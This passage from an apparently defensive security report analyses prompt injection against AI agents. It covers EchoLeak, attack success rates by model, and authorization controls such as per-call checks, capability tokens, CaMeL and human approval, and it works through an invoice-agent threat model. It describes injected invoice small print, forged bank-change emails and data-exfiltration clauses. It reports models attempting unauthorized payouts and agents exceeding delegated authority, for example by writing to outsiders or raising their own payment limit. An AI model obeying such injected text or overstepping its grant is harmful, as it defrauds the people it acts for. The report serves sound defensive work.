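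TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and called it "AI command injection". Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own systems, so customers didn't need to do anything. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* adds that, according to Microsoft, no attacker had accessed sensitive user data. EchoLeak shows that injection can defeat several defences in a widely used product, but it isn't a case of theft.

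The attack didn't need to break Copilot's strict access rules, because they let Copilot read the private data that the employee could read. Like OWASP's example of goal hijack, the attack abuses delegated authority.

Aim Labs used the term "LLM Scope Violation" and argued that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. This treats the email almost as a principal, whose low permission level should stay with its text inside the model. Ordinary identity systems instead give permissions to people and programs.

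EchoLeak broke three of Siu and colleagues' four properties: action alignment, source authorization and data isolation. Data isolation was the easiest to check because company data was going to an outside server that had no right to it. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The invoice assistant needs the first two for its job and would gain the third if the company let it email suppliers.

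### How often attacks succeed

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares how 27 models respond to injected text that presents an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which suit high-volume work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

An attempt means the model issued the unauthorised tool call or produced a marker string that proved it had obeyed. The tests used dummy data and blocked all real outbound traffic. The rates therefore measure how often a model proposes something harmful, which a check outside the model might still stop.

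Rates varied widely between individual models. Among the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt every time. Among the flagships, GLM-5.2 did so in 8.7% of trials and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but other flagships had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Even so, a company that uses a cheap model to read attachments in bulk may be exposing its most easily misled component to text written by strangers.

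Mellafe Zuvic's separate paired tests show how much the wording matters. Mistral Large attempted the harmful action in 2.7% of trials when the injection was crude and 45.9% when it appeared to be part of the task. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. The effect reversed for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, whose rate in Spanish fell from 24% to 4%. One author wrote all these scenarios, and each lasted a single turn. In another test, closer to the invoice assistant, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials after receiving a message posing as a routine finance update.

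Developers report much lower attack success rates for their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, and VentureBeat gives the February results for Claude Opus 4.6. The Google figures from SecurityWeek are from 2025 and cover much older models.

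| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A graphical interface, without added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | A benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
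| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents in 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Emails that the attacker improves after each failure | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | The same | 53.6% |

Only rows that share a test are comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* stresses that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its own test environments, not the likelihood of a real breach. OpenAI generates its test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and trains its models against the same approach, so a human attacker using different methods might do better.

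Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would bring the chance of at least one success to 79%. Reaching that level took about 200 attempts, so some scenarios probably resist almost any number of them. If attempts on GPT-6 Astra were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330. This estimate overstates the risk if some scenarios are nearly immune, and understates it if the attacker learns from each failure.

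*Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition, whose results were published in March, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They had to hijack the agent without its user noticing, and they succeeded at least once against every model.

The results for Google's models depended heavily on the attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted the harmful action in Mellafe Zuvic's comparison, but Gemini 3 Pro followed the instructions in 92.6% of the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had refined against another model. The tests used different versions of Gemini, but the difference between the attacks was greater. An analyst who wants a useful figure for the invoice assistant should test the whole installation with attacks adapted to it.

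### The argument that agents may always fall for injection

The Decoder reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a reason based on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. They apply the theory to an agent's actions and describe injection as supplying a false value for one of these five elements. A forged approval, for example, falsifies the conditions.

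The proof compares two cases in which the same email, sent from a supplier's mailbox, announces that the supplier has changed banks. In one case the announcement is true, and in the other a fraudster who controls the mailbox sent it.

1. After every check it can make, the assistant has exactly the same information in both cases.
2. It therefore has the same probability, *p*, of preparing a payment to the new account.
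3. The chance of wrongly paying the fraudster is *p*, and the chance of wrongly refusing the honest supplier is 1 − *p*.
4. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. If the assistant always responds the same way to the same information, one of the two errors is certain.

The proof is sound, but its first step assumes that such a pair of cases exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown this for every installation. A call to the supplier's known telephone number would usually distinguish these two cases. They reply that an attacker can invent an unlimited range of stories, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This is true, but a company mainly needs to protect a limited number of dangerous actions. If the assistant can never pay an unverified account, inventing a new reason to pay one won't help the fraudster.

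Paying a fraudster is also a more serious error than paying an honest supplier a few days late, because the money may be lost for good. Although the proof shows that a company can't avoid both errors, the company can choose the less harmful one by setting *p* to zero for unverified accounts and accepting the delays.

The proof isn't specific to AI, since an employee who received the same email and couldn't check it would face the same choice. It also doesn't cover the dishonest supplier's small print, because the assistant already had enough information to refuse. The employee had asked for new invoices only, and the supplier had no authority to change that. A better model could avoid that error, although nobody has shown how to make a model avoid all such errors.

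The researchers' own experiments suggest that many failures are avoidable. The assistant in the 96.7% result could only send email, so it could not check the user's sent mail for the forged message. Another experiment used 100 scenarios with no attacker. In each, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a job the user had authorised and to write to an outsider, which she had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed her approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never wrote to the outsider, and GPT-5.2 did so in 12% of scenarios.

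Seeing normal requests first also helped, though unevenly. In 300 further scenarios, agents received a request that went beyond what the user had delegated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out in 29.9% of cases with no history, but in 7.0% after seeing some legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%.

The argument does show that an agent will sometimes be wrong if it must act on claims it can't check, however capable it becomes. This limits its autonomy, but it doesn't follow that any particular harmful payment is unavoidable.

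### An authorization bypass or a class of its own

Surapani and colleagues classify injection as a way of bypassing authorization, and indirect injection as a variant of the confused deputy. The invoice enters as data, but the assistant treats part of it as if it came from the employee, so the supplier acts with her authority. On this view, the danger depends much more on how much authority the agent has at that moment than on how clever the text is. Mellafe Zuvic also describes an agent that executes such calls as a classic confused deputy.

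The argument for treating this attack as a separate class is that nobody falsified an identity or a permission. Siu and colleagues count an attack as a confused deputy only if the user lacks the permission herself. The accounts employee is allowed to prepare payments, so the hostile invoice doesn't qualify. It is indirect injection, because the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the action didn't serve the task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian likewise see injection as increasingly a problem of judgement.

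Much of the disagreement comes from naming different parties as the requester. If the employee is the requester, she has permission to make the payment and the assistant isn't a confused deputy. If the supplier is the requester, a party without permission has used the assistant's permission, as in Hardy's original case. The second description fits better, because the supplier chose the payment. But Hardy's remedy depends on knowing who supplied each part of a request. Tymshare's programmers knew which file name came from the user, whereas the assistant's program has no reliable record of which parts of a proposed call came from the supplier.

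An analyst can therefore record injection as the way in and abuse of delegated authority as the result. The classification still affects which defence a company relies on most. If injection is mainly a failure to understand language, the company should improve its models and filters and measure how often attacks succeed. If it is an authorization bypass, the company should check each call outside the model and measure what an agent could reach after a successful injection. Surapani and colleagues prefer the second approach because an attacker can keep trying, and even a success rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions.

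They are right about the hostile invoice, because a rule in the payment system that refused any invoice on hold would stop the payment, however persuasive the small print was. An inflated amount on a new invoice would still get through unless someone or something compared it with what the company ordered, and neither a token nor an injection filter contains the order details.

The classification also affects incident response. A team that treats the hostile invoice purely as an access problem may narrow the assistant's permissions but leave the email in the mailbox, where the assistant could read it again. The team also has to remove the text from stored memory and find out which other agents received it. Surapani and colleagues describe research on "prompt infection", in which an injected instruction copies itself from one agent to the next.

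## Choosing controls and where to enforce them

Nobody can list in advance every sentence that might mislead an agent, so a company should plan for when one succeeds. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) turn this idea into a design standard they call the untrusted-model property. It assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Even then, the agent must not be able to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, a stolen credential must not work outside its own workload, and the records must trace every privileged action back to a grant.

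A check that the model performs can't meet this standard, because an attacker who controls the model also controls the result. An instruction such as "never pay an unverified account" fails for the same reason, however firmly the developer words it. Ordinary software therefore has to check each tool call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs, and be able to block it. The standard still assumes that the sign-in system, the checking software and the workload certificates all work.

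Most agent software already restricts which tools a model can call, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. Per-call authorization also checks each call with its actual arguments. If capability gating allows the invoice assistant to prepare payments, per-call authorization determines whether it may prepare a specific payment, given the amount and the receiving account. Checking the account number's format is not enough, because a fraudster's account number has the same format as a supplier's.

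### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop and connects the model to its tools. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to the payment company Stripe. The audit covered specific versions of the public source code and found that none of the three had a check that examines the arguments of each proposed call and refuses by default.

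LangChain and LangGraph find the tool the model named, usually check the format of its input, and run it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a list of allowed actions and can use a restricted API key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer and currency the model supplies. When Mellafe Zuvic tested LangChain with a fixed malicious call to change a merchant's payout account, LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system.

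Dantuluri and Sundi's audit followed in August and covered LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's July authorization rules. They rated each against eight requirements, including narrower authority at every handover, prompt revocation and decisions made outside the model. The three frameworks met none by default. MCP fully met the requirement for short-lived tokens and partly met five others.

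Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills this gap. Their ratings of MCP also depend on their own reading of the rules, and two of their tables are inconsistent on three of the eight requirements. The finding on LangGraph is better supported, since Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion independently.

The audits cover only default behavior, so they can't show how many companies have added their own checks. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and LangChain lets developers add human approval. Mellafe Zuvic could not see what Stripe's remote servers do. But a study cited by Dantuluri and Sundi suggests that many operators lack even basic protections. Of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth-enabled servers that the researchers tested had at least one OAuth flaw.

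### One payment call through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a per-call check, ScopeGate. Suppose the invoice assistant proposes a payment of £4,200 to a supplier. ScopeGate would handle the call as follows:

1. **Scope.** It looks for the payment tool in the company's policy and refuses any tool that isn't listed.
2. **Authorization.** It compares the account number with a list of verified accounts. A fraudster's account fails here.
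3. **Money ceiling.** It checks that the amount is an ordinary number between zero and the limit, say £10,000.
4. **Idempotency.** It requires a key that identifies this payment, so that a repeated call doesn't pay twice. The key has to come from the program, since the model could invent one.
5. **Default deny.** It allows the call only if every check has passed. An error in ScopeGate itself counts as a refusal.

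In the mock payment system, ScopeGate refused the malicious call that LangChain had carried out. Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 prepared ways around it, such as lookalike characters in an account number, and none worked on the final version. The tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which accepted "not a number", a special value for undefined results. The prototype refused amounts greater than the ceiling, but "not a number" never counts as greater than anything.

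In another test, an AI attacker received the reason for each refusal and tried again. Over 40 rounds it made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other rounds produced malformed output, and the last two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate correctly allowed. The test shows that one attacker searched for a mistake in the code and didn't find one. It doesn't estimate a failure rate, because ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to rule out that it wrongly refuses as many as one in four.

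The policy must come from somewhere the model can't influence, even indirectly. The invoice assistant copies bank details into the ledger, so if ScopeGate took its list of verified accounts from the ledger, an attacker could use a hostile invoice to add an account and then have it paid. ScopeGate must take the list from a supplier register that the assistant can't edit.

The check can run inside the agent's program, in a separate process on the same machine, or at a gateway that all the company's agents share. The rules are the same in each place, but some agents could bypass them. An agent that can only choose from a fixed list of tools can't bypass a check in its own program. A coding agent that runs commands could contact a service directly, so its check belongs at a gateway, with network rules that block every other route. If the company controls the service, it should enforce the most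 important rules in the service itself, so that they also apply to a thief with a copied token.

### An authorization broker for agents that delegate

ScopeGate checks one agent's calls. When agents hand work to each other, something also has to check that each one received its authority properly. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker for this, which decides whether a call may go ahead as well as handling credentials:

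1. Each agent proves its identity with a workload certificate.
2. The user's grant becomes a token that lists what the main agent may do.
3. When the main agent passes on part of the work, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the sub-agent.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and its limits without consulting a model and records the whole chain of grants.
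5. Cancelling a token also cancels every token derived from it.

Ordinary token exchange lets the company decide whether to do what steps 3 and 5 require. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a test and withstood 11 attacks on its design. As the researchers expected, an attacker who could present a sub-agent's certificate could still use that sub-agent's stolen token.

They also measured how many actions a compromised sub-agent could carry out in 2,000 random scenarios. It could carry out all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with an unrestricted bearer token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. The size of this gap means little, because the researchers chose the number 8,100, and doubling it would have doubled the gap. The more useful result is that, with the broker, the sub-agent's reach depended only on its task, so adding more tools to the environment would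 not have increased it.

The tests used a synthetic setting with no language model, and each task came with an exact list of permitted actions, unlike a request such as "sort out the disputed invoices". Dantuluri and Sundi haven't released the broker's code, so others can't repeat the tests. Encouragingly, each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, so the main burden is running the broker and writing its rules.

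### What still gets through

Both designs enforce only the limits that somebody has written down. The payment for invoices on hold, requested in the dishonest supplier's small print, would pass every step of ScopeGate if the amount was below the ceiling. A ceiling on each payment also does not limit the total, so ten different payments of £9,000 would all pass a limit of £10,000. No general-purpose product includes the rules the company needs for its own business, such as refusing invoices on hold and comparing each amount with the purchase order.

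ScopeGate's other gap is that it doesn't examine what the agent tells its user. A hostile invoice could lead the agent to report that the finance department has already confirmed a supplier's new bank account. If the employee believes this and updates the supplier register herself, the register will list the fraudster's account as verified. The agent's text can also carry data out of the company, as in EchoLeak, where the data left inside a web address. The program that displays the agent's answers should therefore not load images from unapproved sites or open links to them.

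### Permissions tied to a purpose

Some harmful calls use a permitted tool with the wrong data or for the wrong task. To catch them, *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) attaches more conditions to each grant. A grant specifies its holder and purpose, the kinds of data the holder may handle, what the holder may do with the data, where the holder may send it and how many further handovers are allowed. Every handover must also obey attenuation, which means it cannot pass on more authority than the holder has.

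In the DelegateGuard example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent hands the formatting to a worker. A clause planted in the contract instructs the worker to send parts of the text to an outside address. The worker's grant allows it to send confidential clauses only to the user, so DelegateGuard blocks the transfer. The software that fetched the data labels it as confidential, so the model can't remove the labels.

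The researchers tested DelegateGuard with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on five kinds of office work. Without protection, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs (84%). With DelegateGuard, it leaked in 9 (20%), and the agents completed all 45 runs that had no attack. All nine leaks were in code review, where every attacked run leaked, so the 20% isn't a general failure rate. The reviewer's legitimate output is a public comment, and DelegateGuard doesn't read what a comment contains. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores content and allows a harmless message to a public destination also allows a secret in the same form.

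In a related test, a filter that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but it let the agents complete only 20% of their legitimate tasks. A plain list of permitted destinations allowed no more leakage than DelegateGuard, but it also allowed ten other unauthorized actions that DelegateGuard blocked. In these, an agent continued after its task was cancelled or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

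These results depend on careful grants. When the researchers added a single outside address for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system, AgentCap, that issues a separate short-lived token for each approved call. It adds some checks that ScopeGate lacks. It can require earlier steps, such as reading the balance before sending money. It can also refuse a permission if somebody has listed it as forbidden in combination with others the agent already holds. A companion tool checks the policy in advance. In one policy with eight permissions, it found that two contradictory rules prevented any agent from ever deleting a customer.

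AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from. If the recipient of a payment appears only in untrusted text, such as an email, it refuses the call. This works well when the user has named the recipient, but less well for the invoice assistant, because the amount of a new invoice normally appears only in the supplier's document. Checking the amount would block these invoices, but skipping the check would let an inflated amount through.

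On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections, AgentCap reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 45.6% to 5.1% and on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. In tests without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. The attacks that still succeeded, on GPT-4o and in a second benchmark, either aimed only to change the agent's answer or used arguments and fields that the policy didn't cover. The researchers ran each test once. They wrote the policies from descriptions of the user tasks being tested, so a company with less predictable work should expect a larger drop in completed tasks.

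### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Information-flow control follows data through a system and restricts what it can affect. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, applies this to agents. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. For the invoice assistant, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a short program that finds the new invoices, enters each one and prepares its payment.
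2. A second model, which has no tools, reads each invoice and returns the values that the program asks for.
3. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and records where each value came from.
4. Before each call, the interpreter applies the company's policy. For example, it can refuse to pay an account number that came from an email.

The small print can't add a payment, because the planning model finishes the program before anything opens the invoice. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the second model can only change the value that model returns. That value could still be the payment amount, so the policy in step 4 matters.

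*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on groups of agents without any such policy. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Without CaMeL, most of the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The attacks that succeeded with CaMeL did so because one agent pasted text from an untrusted source into its instructions to the next agent, whose planning model then treated the text as a request from its user. When the researchers made agents send such text separately from their instructions, no attack succeeded.

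CaMeL's main drawback is that it leaves some tasks unfinished. A plan written in advance can't respond to what the agent discovers along the way, and a strict policy blocks some legitimate uses of outside data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured the effect of CaMeL's policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without the policies and 18 with them. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports an even lower completion rate for CaMeL across the whole benchmark. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o it needed 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent on a typical task.

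| System and test | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard, five office workflows, Qwen2.5-7B | 9 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 5.1% | 78.4%, down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 0% | Down 7.2 points |
| CaMeL without policies, AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 completed runs | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL with policies, AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 completed runs | 18 of 48 |
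| CaMeL, all of AgentDojo, *SecureClaw*'s test | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different tasks, models and policies. They suggest that the number of tasks lost to security controls depends heavily on how much the tasks rely on outside text. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that stronger models generally lost fewer tasks to CaMeL's restrictions, so these losses may shrink as models improve.

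Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL starts afresh after a failed attempt without tracking what the failure reveals, so an attacker who can cause many failures could learn a secret piece by piece. Their own agent runs on software mathematically proven to stop untrusted data from influencing protected actions except where the agent's program explicitly allows it. It completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

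In those two cases, the task was to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. An invoice assistant routinely does much the same thing. Information-flow control can block the false file only by blocking the real one too, so the company has to check the bill against another source, such as its purchase orders.

### Human approval

Any of these checks can pass a doubtful call to a person instead of refusing it. People are better than software at judging a call's purpose, but they become less attentive over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

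Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the testers were working in a test environment with little to lose and Anthropic published the figures to support a change to its product. Even so, the decline over a session is a reason to be cautious about asking users for approval often.

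Identity teams will recognise this approval fatigue from repeated login prompts. A thief who has an employee's password can send sign-in requests to her phone until she accepts one to make them stop. Many sign-in systems now ask her to type a number from the login screen, which she can't see unless she started the login herself. This check doesn't help with agent requests, because she did start the task they come from and instead needs to know what the call will do.

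Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested better explanations. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An injected note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the report.

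Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

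Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two displays could be chance, and even with the best one, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. It also took twice as long to review as the short description, so it is practical only for a few important actions.

Users can also set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven, while those who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%. The rule writers had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the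 decision, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Yan added some people to the second group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison, but writing rules did not guarantee protection.

A company can also have software answer routine approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that confining the coding agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut the number of requests by 84%. Anthropic has since made a second model the default reviewer, and in the experiment it refused 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But because the reviewer is also a model, it doesn't meet the untrusted-model standard and can't replace a fixed rule on payments.

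Approval works best as a separate step in the service, as with the approver who releases payments under her own sign-in. An attacker who controls the assistant can't skip that step or give the approval. To make a real decision, the approver also needs evidence that the assistant didn't write, such as the purchase order and a record of whether the invoice is on hold.

### Which control answers which attack

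The table assumes a careful installation, with per-call checks and approval requests in the agent's own program. It separates abuse of delegated authority that breaks a rule software can check from abuse that doesn't, because controls differ greatly between the two. "Limits" means the control reduces the attack's chance of success or the damage it does.

| Control | Credential theft | Impersonation | Abuse that breaks a rule | Abuse that no rule forbids | Privilege escalation |
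|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-constrained tokens | Stops | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect |
| Verified senders, approved servers and a separate identity for the agent | Limits | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow, short-lived grants | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Per-call authorization | No effect | Limits | Stops | No effect | Limits |
| Purpose-bound capabilities | Limits | Limits | Stops | No effect | Limits |
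| Information-flow control | Limits | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Human approval | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |

Per-call authorization and human approval have no effect on credential theft here because a thief with a copied token can call the service directly. If the service makes those checks itself, both entries become "limits".

Controls cannot stop abuse that no rule forbids. The best response is to forbid as much of this abuse as possible by writing down limits that staff now apply from common sense.

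A company starting from nothing should first give the agent its own identity and remove every tool and permission the agent doesn't need. This uses systems the company probably already has and reduces the damage from every class of attack. Next, the company should keep credentials away from the model and use sender-constrained tokens wherever the services accept them.

Per-call authorization should come third, starting with the tools that move money, send data outside the company, delete records or change permissions. A few exact rules for these tools are more useful than a vague policy covering them all. When an action is hard to undo and rules alone can't fully determine whether to allow it, the service itself should require human approval. The company should keep the number of approval requests low enough for people to read them.

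Purpose-bound capabilities become worthwhile once agents pass work to other agents. Information-flow control suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as processing invoices, better than open-ended research. Before adopting either control, the company should run its ordinary tasks with the control in place and count how many still finish, because staff who can't get their work done will find a way around it.

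## A worked assessment of an invoice-handling agent

Suppose the company built its invoice assistant in a hurry, with broad permissions and no separate person to release payments. The company keeps its mail in Microsoft 365 and pays suppliers through Mercury, a US financial technology company. The permission names and default token lifetimes below are real, but the number of suppliers, the payment limit and the attackers' chances of success are illustrative.

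### The first version

The assistant reaches the employee's mailbox through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use for Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft offers most mail permissions in two forms. A delegated permission covers the signed-in user's mail, while an application permission covers every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it. The developers chose the delegated form and requested `Mail.ReadWrite` to file invoices, `Mail.Send` to answer suppliers, and `offline_access` to obtain a refresh token.

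For payments, they created a "Read and Write" token. According to Mercury's *Getting Started*, this token can pay without an administrator's approval and manage saved payees. The assistant pays with `createTransaction`, which sends the money immediately and doesn't run the company's approval rules, according to Mercury's *Send Money*. The only limit is a cap of $10,000 per payment, set in the assistant's own settings file.

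| Principal | Credential | What it can do | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts employee | Her passkey | Use her mailbox and create ledger entries | When the company closes her account |
| The assistant, for mail | An application secret and a refresh token | `Mail.ReadWrite`, `Mail.Send` and `offline_access` in her mailbox | After 90 days without use |
| The assistant, for payments | A "Read and Write" token | Pay any of 200 saved payees and change their bank details | After 45 days without use |
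| The finance department's MCP server | A ledger service account | Create, change and delete entries | Never |
| The 200 suppliers | None | Nothing directly, but their emails enter the assistant's context | Not applicable |

The table omits the token for the model's host, which is the same in both versions. The suppliers have a row because the content graph connects them to every payment.

| Class | Attack | Precondition | Control now in place | What remains possible |
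|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | A thief copies the application secret and refresh token | Access to the configuration file or a backup of it | None that works against a copy | Reading, deleting and sending the employee's mail |
| Impersonation | A fraudster emails as the finance director and asks for an urgent payment | The assistant takes instructions from the mailbox | A standing instruction to obey only the employee | An immediate payment, if the model believes the email |
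| Abuse of delegated authority | A supplier's small print asks for payment of invoices on hold | The supplier can email an invoice | A standing instruction to pay only new invoices | An immediate payment of up to $10,000, repeated for each held invoice |
| Privilege escalation | A hostile attachment leads the assistant to raise its own payment limit | The assistant saves attachments in the folder that holds its settings | None | Payments above the limit that the finance department set |

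The stolen mail credentials still work after the user changes her password because, according to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, a refresh token issued to a program with its own secret stays valid. An administrator's password reset revokes the token if it is done in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center, but not in the Azure portal. The company's emergency instructions should therefore include revoking the user's refresh tokens, which works in every case.

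The Mercury token is better protected against theft. Mercury's *API Token Security Policies* requires the company to list the IP addresses from which a "Read and Write" token may be used. A thief who copies the token can't use it from any other address, but the list doesn't stop a misled assistant, because its calls come from the approved address.

### Three calculations

The first calculation compares how long a stolen credential stays useful. If one credential lasts 90 days and another lasts an hour, the ratio is:

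*90 × 24 ÷ 1 = 2,160*

The actual difference depends on how the thief behaves. Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* lists a default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes for access tokens, averaging 75, which would make the ratio 1,728. The 90-day limit on a refresh token applies only to inactivity, so regular use extends it. Microsoft also doesn't revoke an old refresh token when the program exchanges it for a new one, so using a stolen copy wouldn't trigger an alert.

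The second calculation counts the payment actions open to a misled assistant. Its token allows three operations on each saved payee: paying at once, queuing a payment for approval, and changing the payee's bank details. With 200 payees, that makes:

*3 × 200 = 600 pairs of operation and payee*

If each call had to match a verified invoice record, only one pair would be possible for a given invoice. The count is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't measure potential loss, because it treats a $50 payment and a $10,000 payment as the same action. It also leaves out new payees, which this token can also be used to create.

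The third calculation estimates the risk from repeated attempts. If each hostile message has a chance *p* of causing a harmful payment, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker might get 100 messages processed in a day, since a commercial invoice agent from Microsoft handles up to 100 emails daily. The 1% is only a round number for illustration, because published success rates range from zero to almost 100% depending on the model and the attack.

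The formula assumes that every message has the same chance of success and that the messages succeed or fail independently. If the attacker instead learns from the first 50 messages and raises the chance to 5% for the other 50, the total rises to about 95%. If all 100 messages are identical and the model always responds to that text in the same way, the total stays at 1%. The company can't tell which figure is closer without testing its own assistant against an attacker who adapts.

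### The redesign

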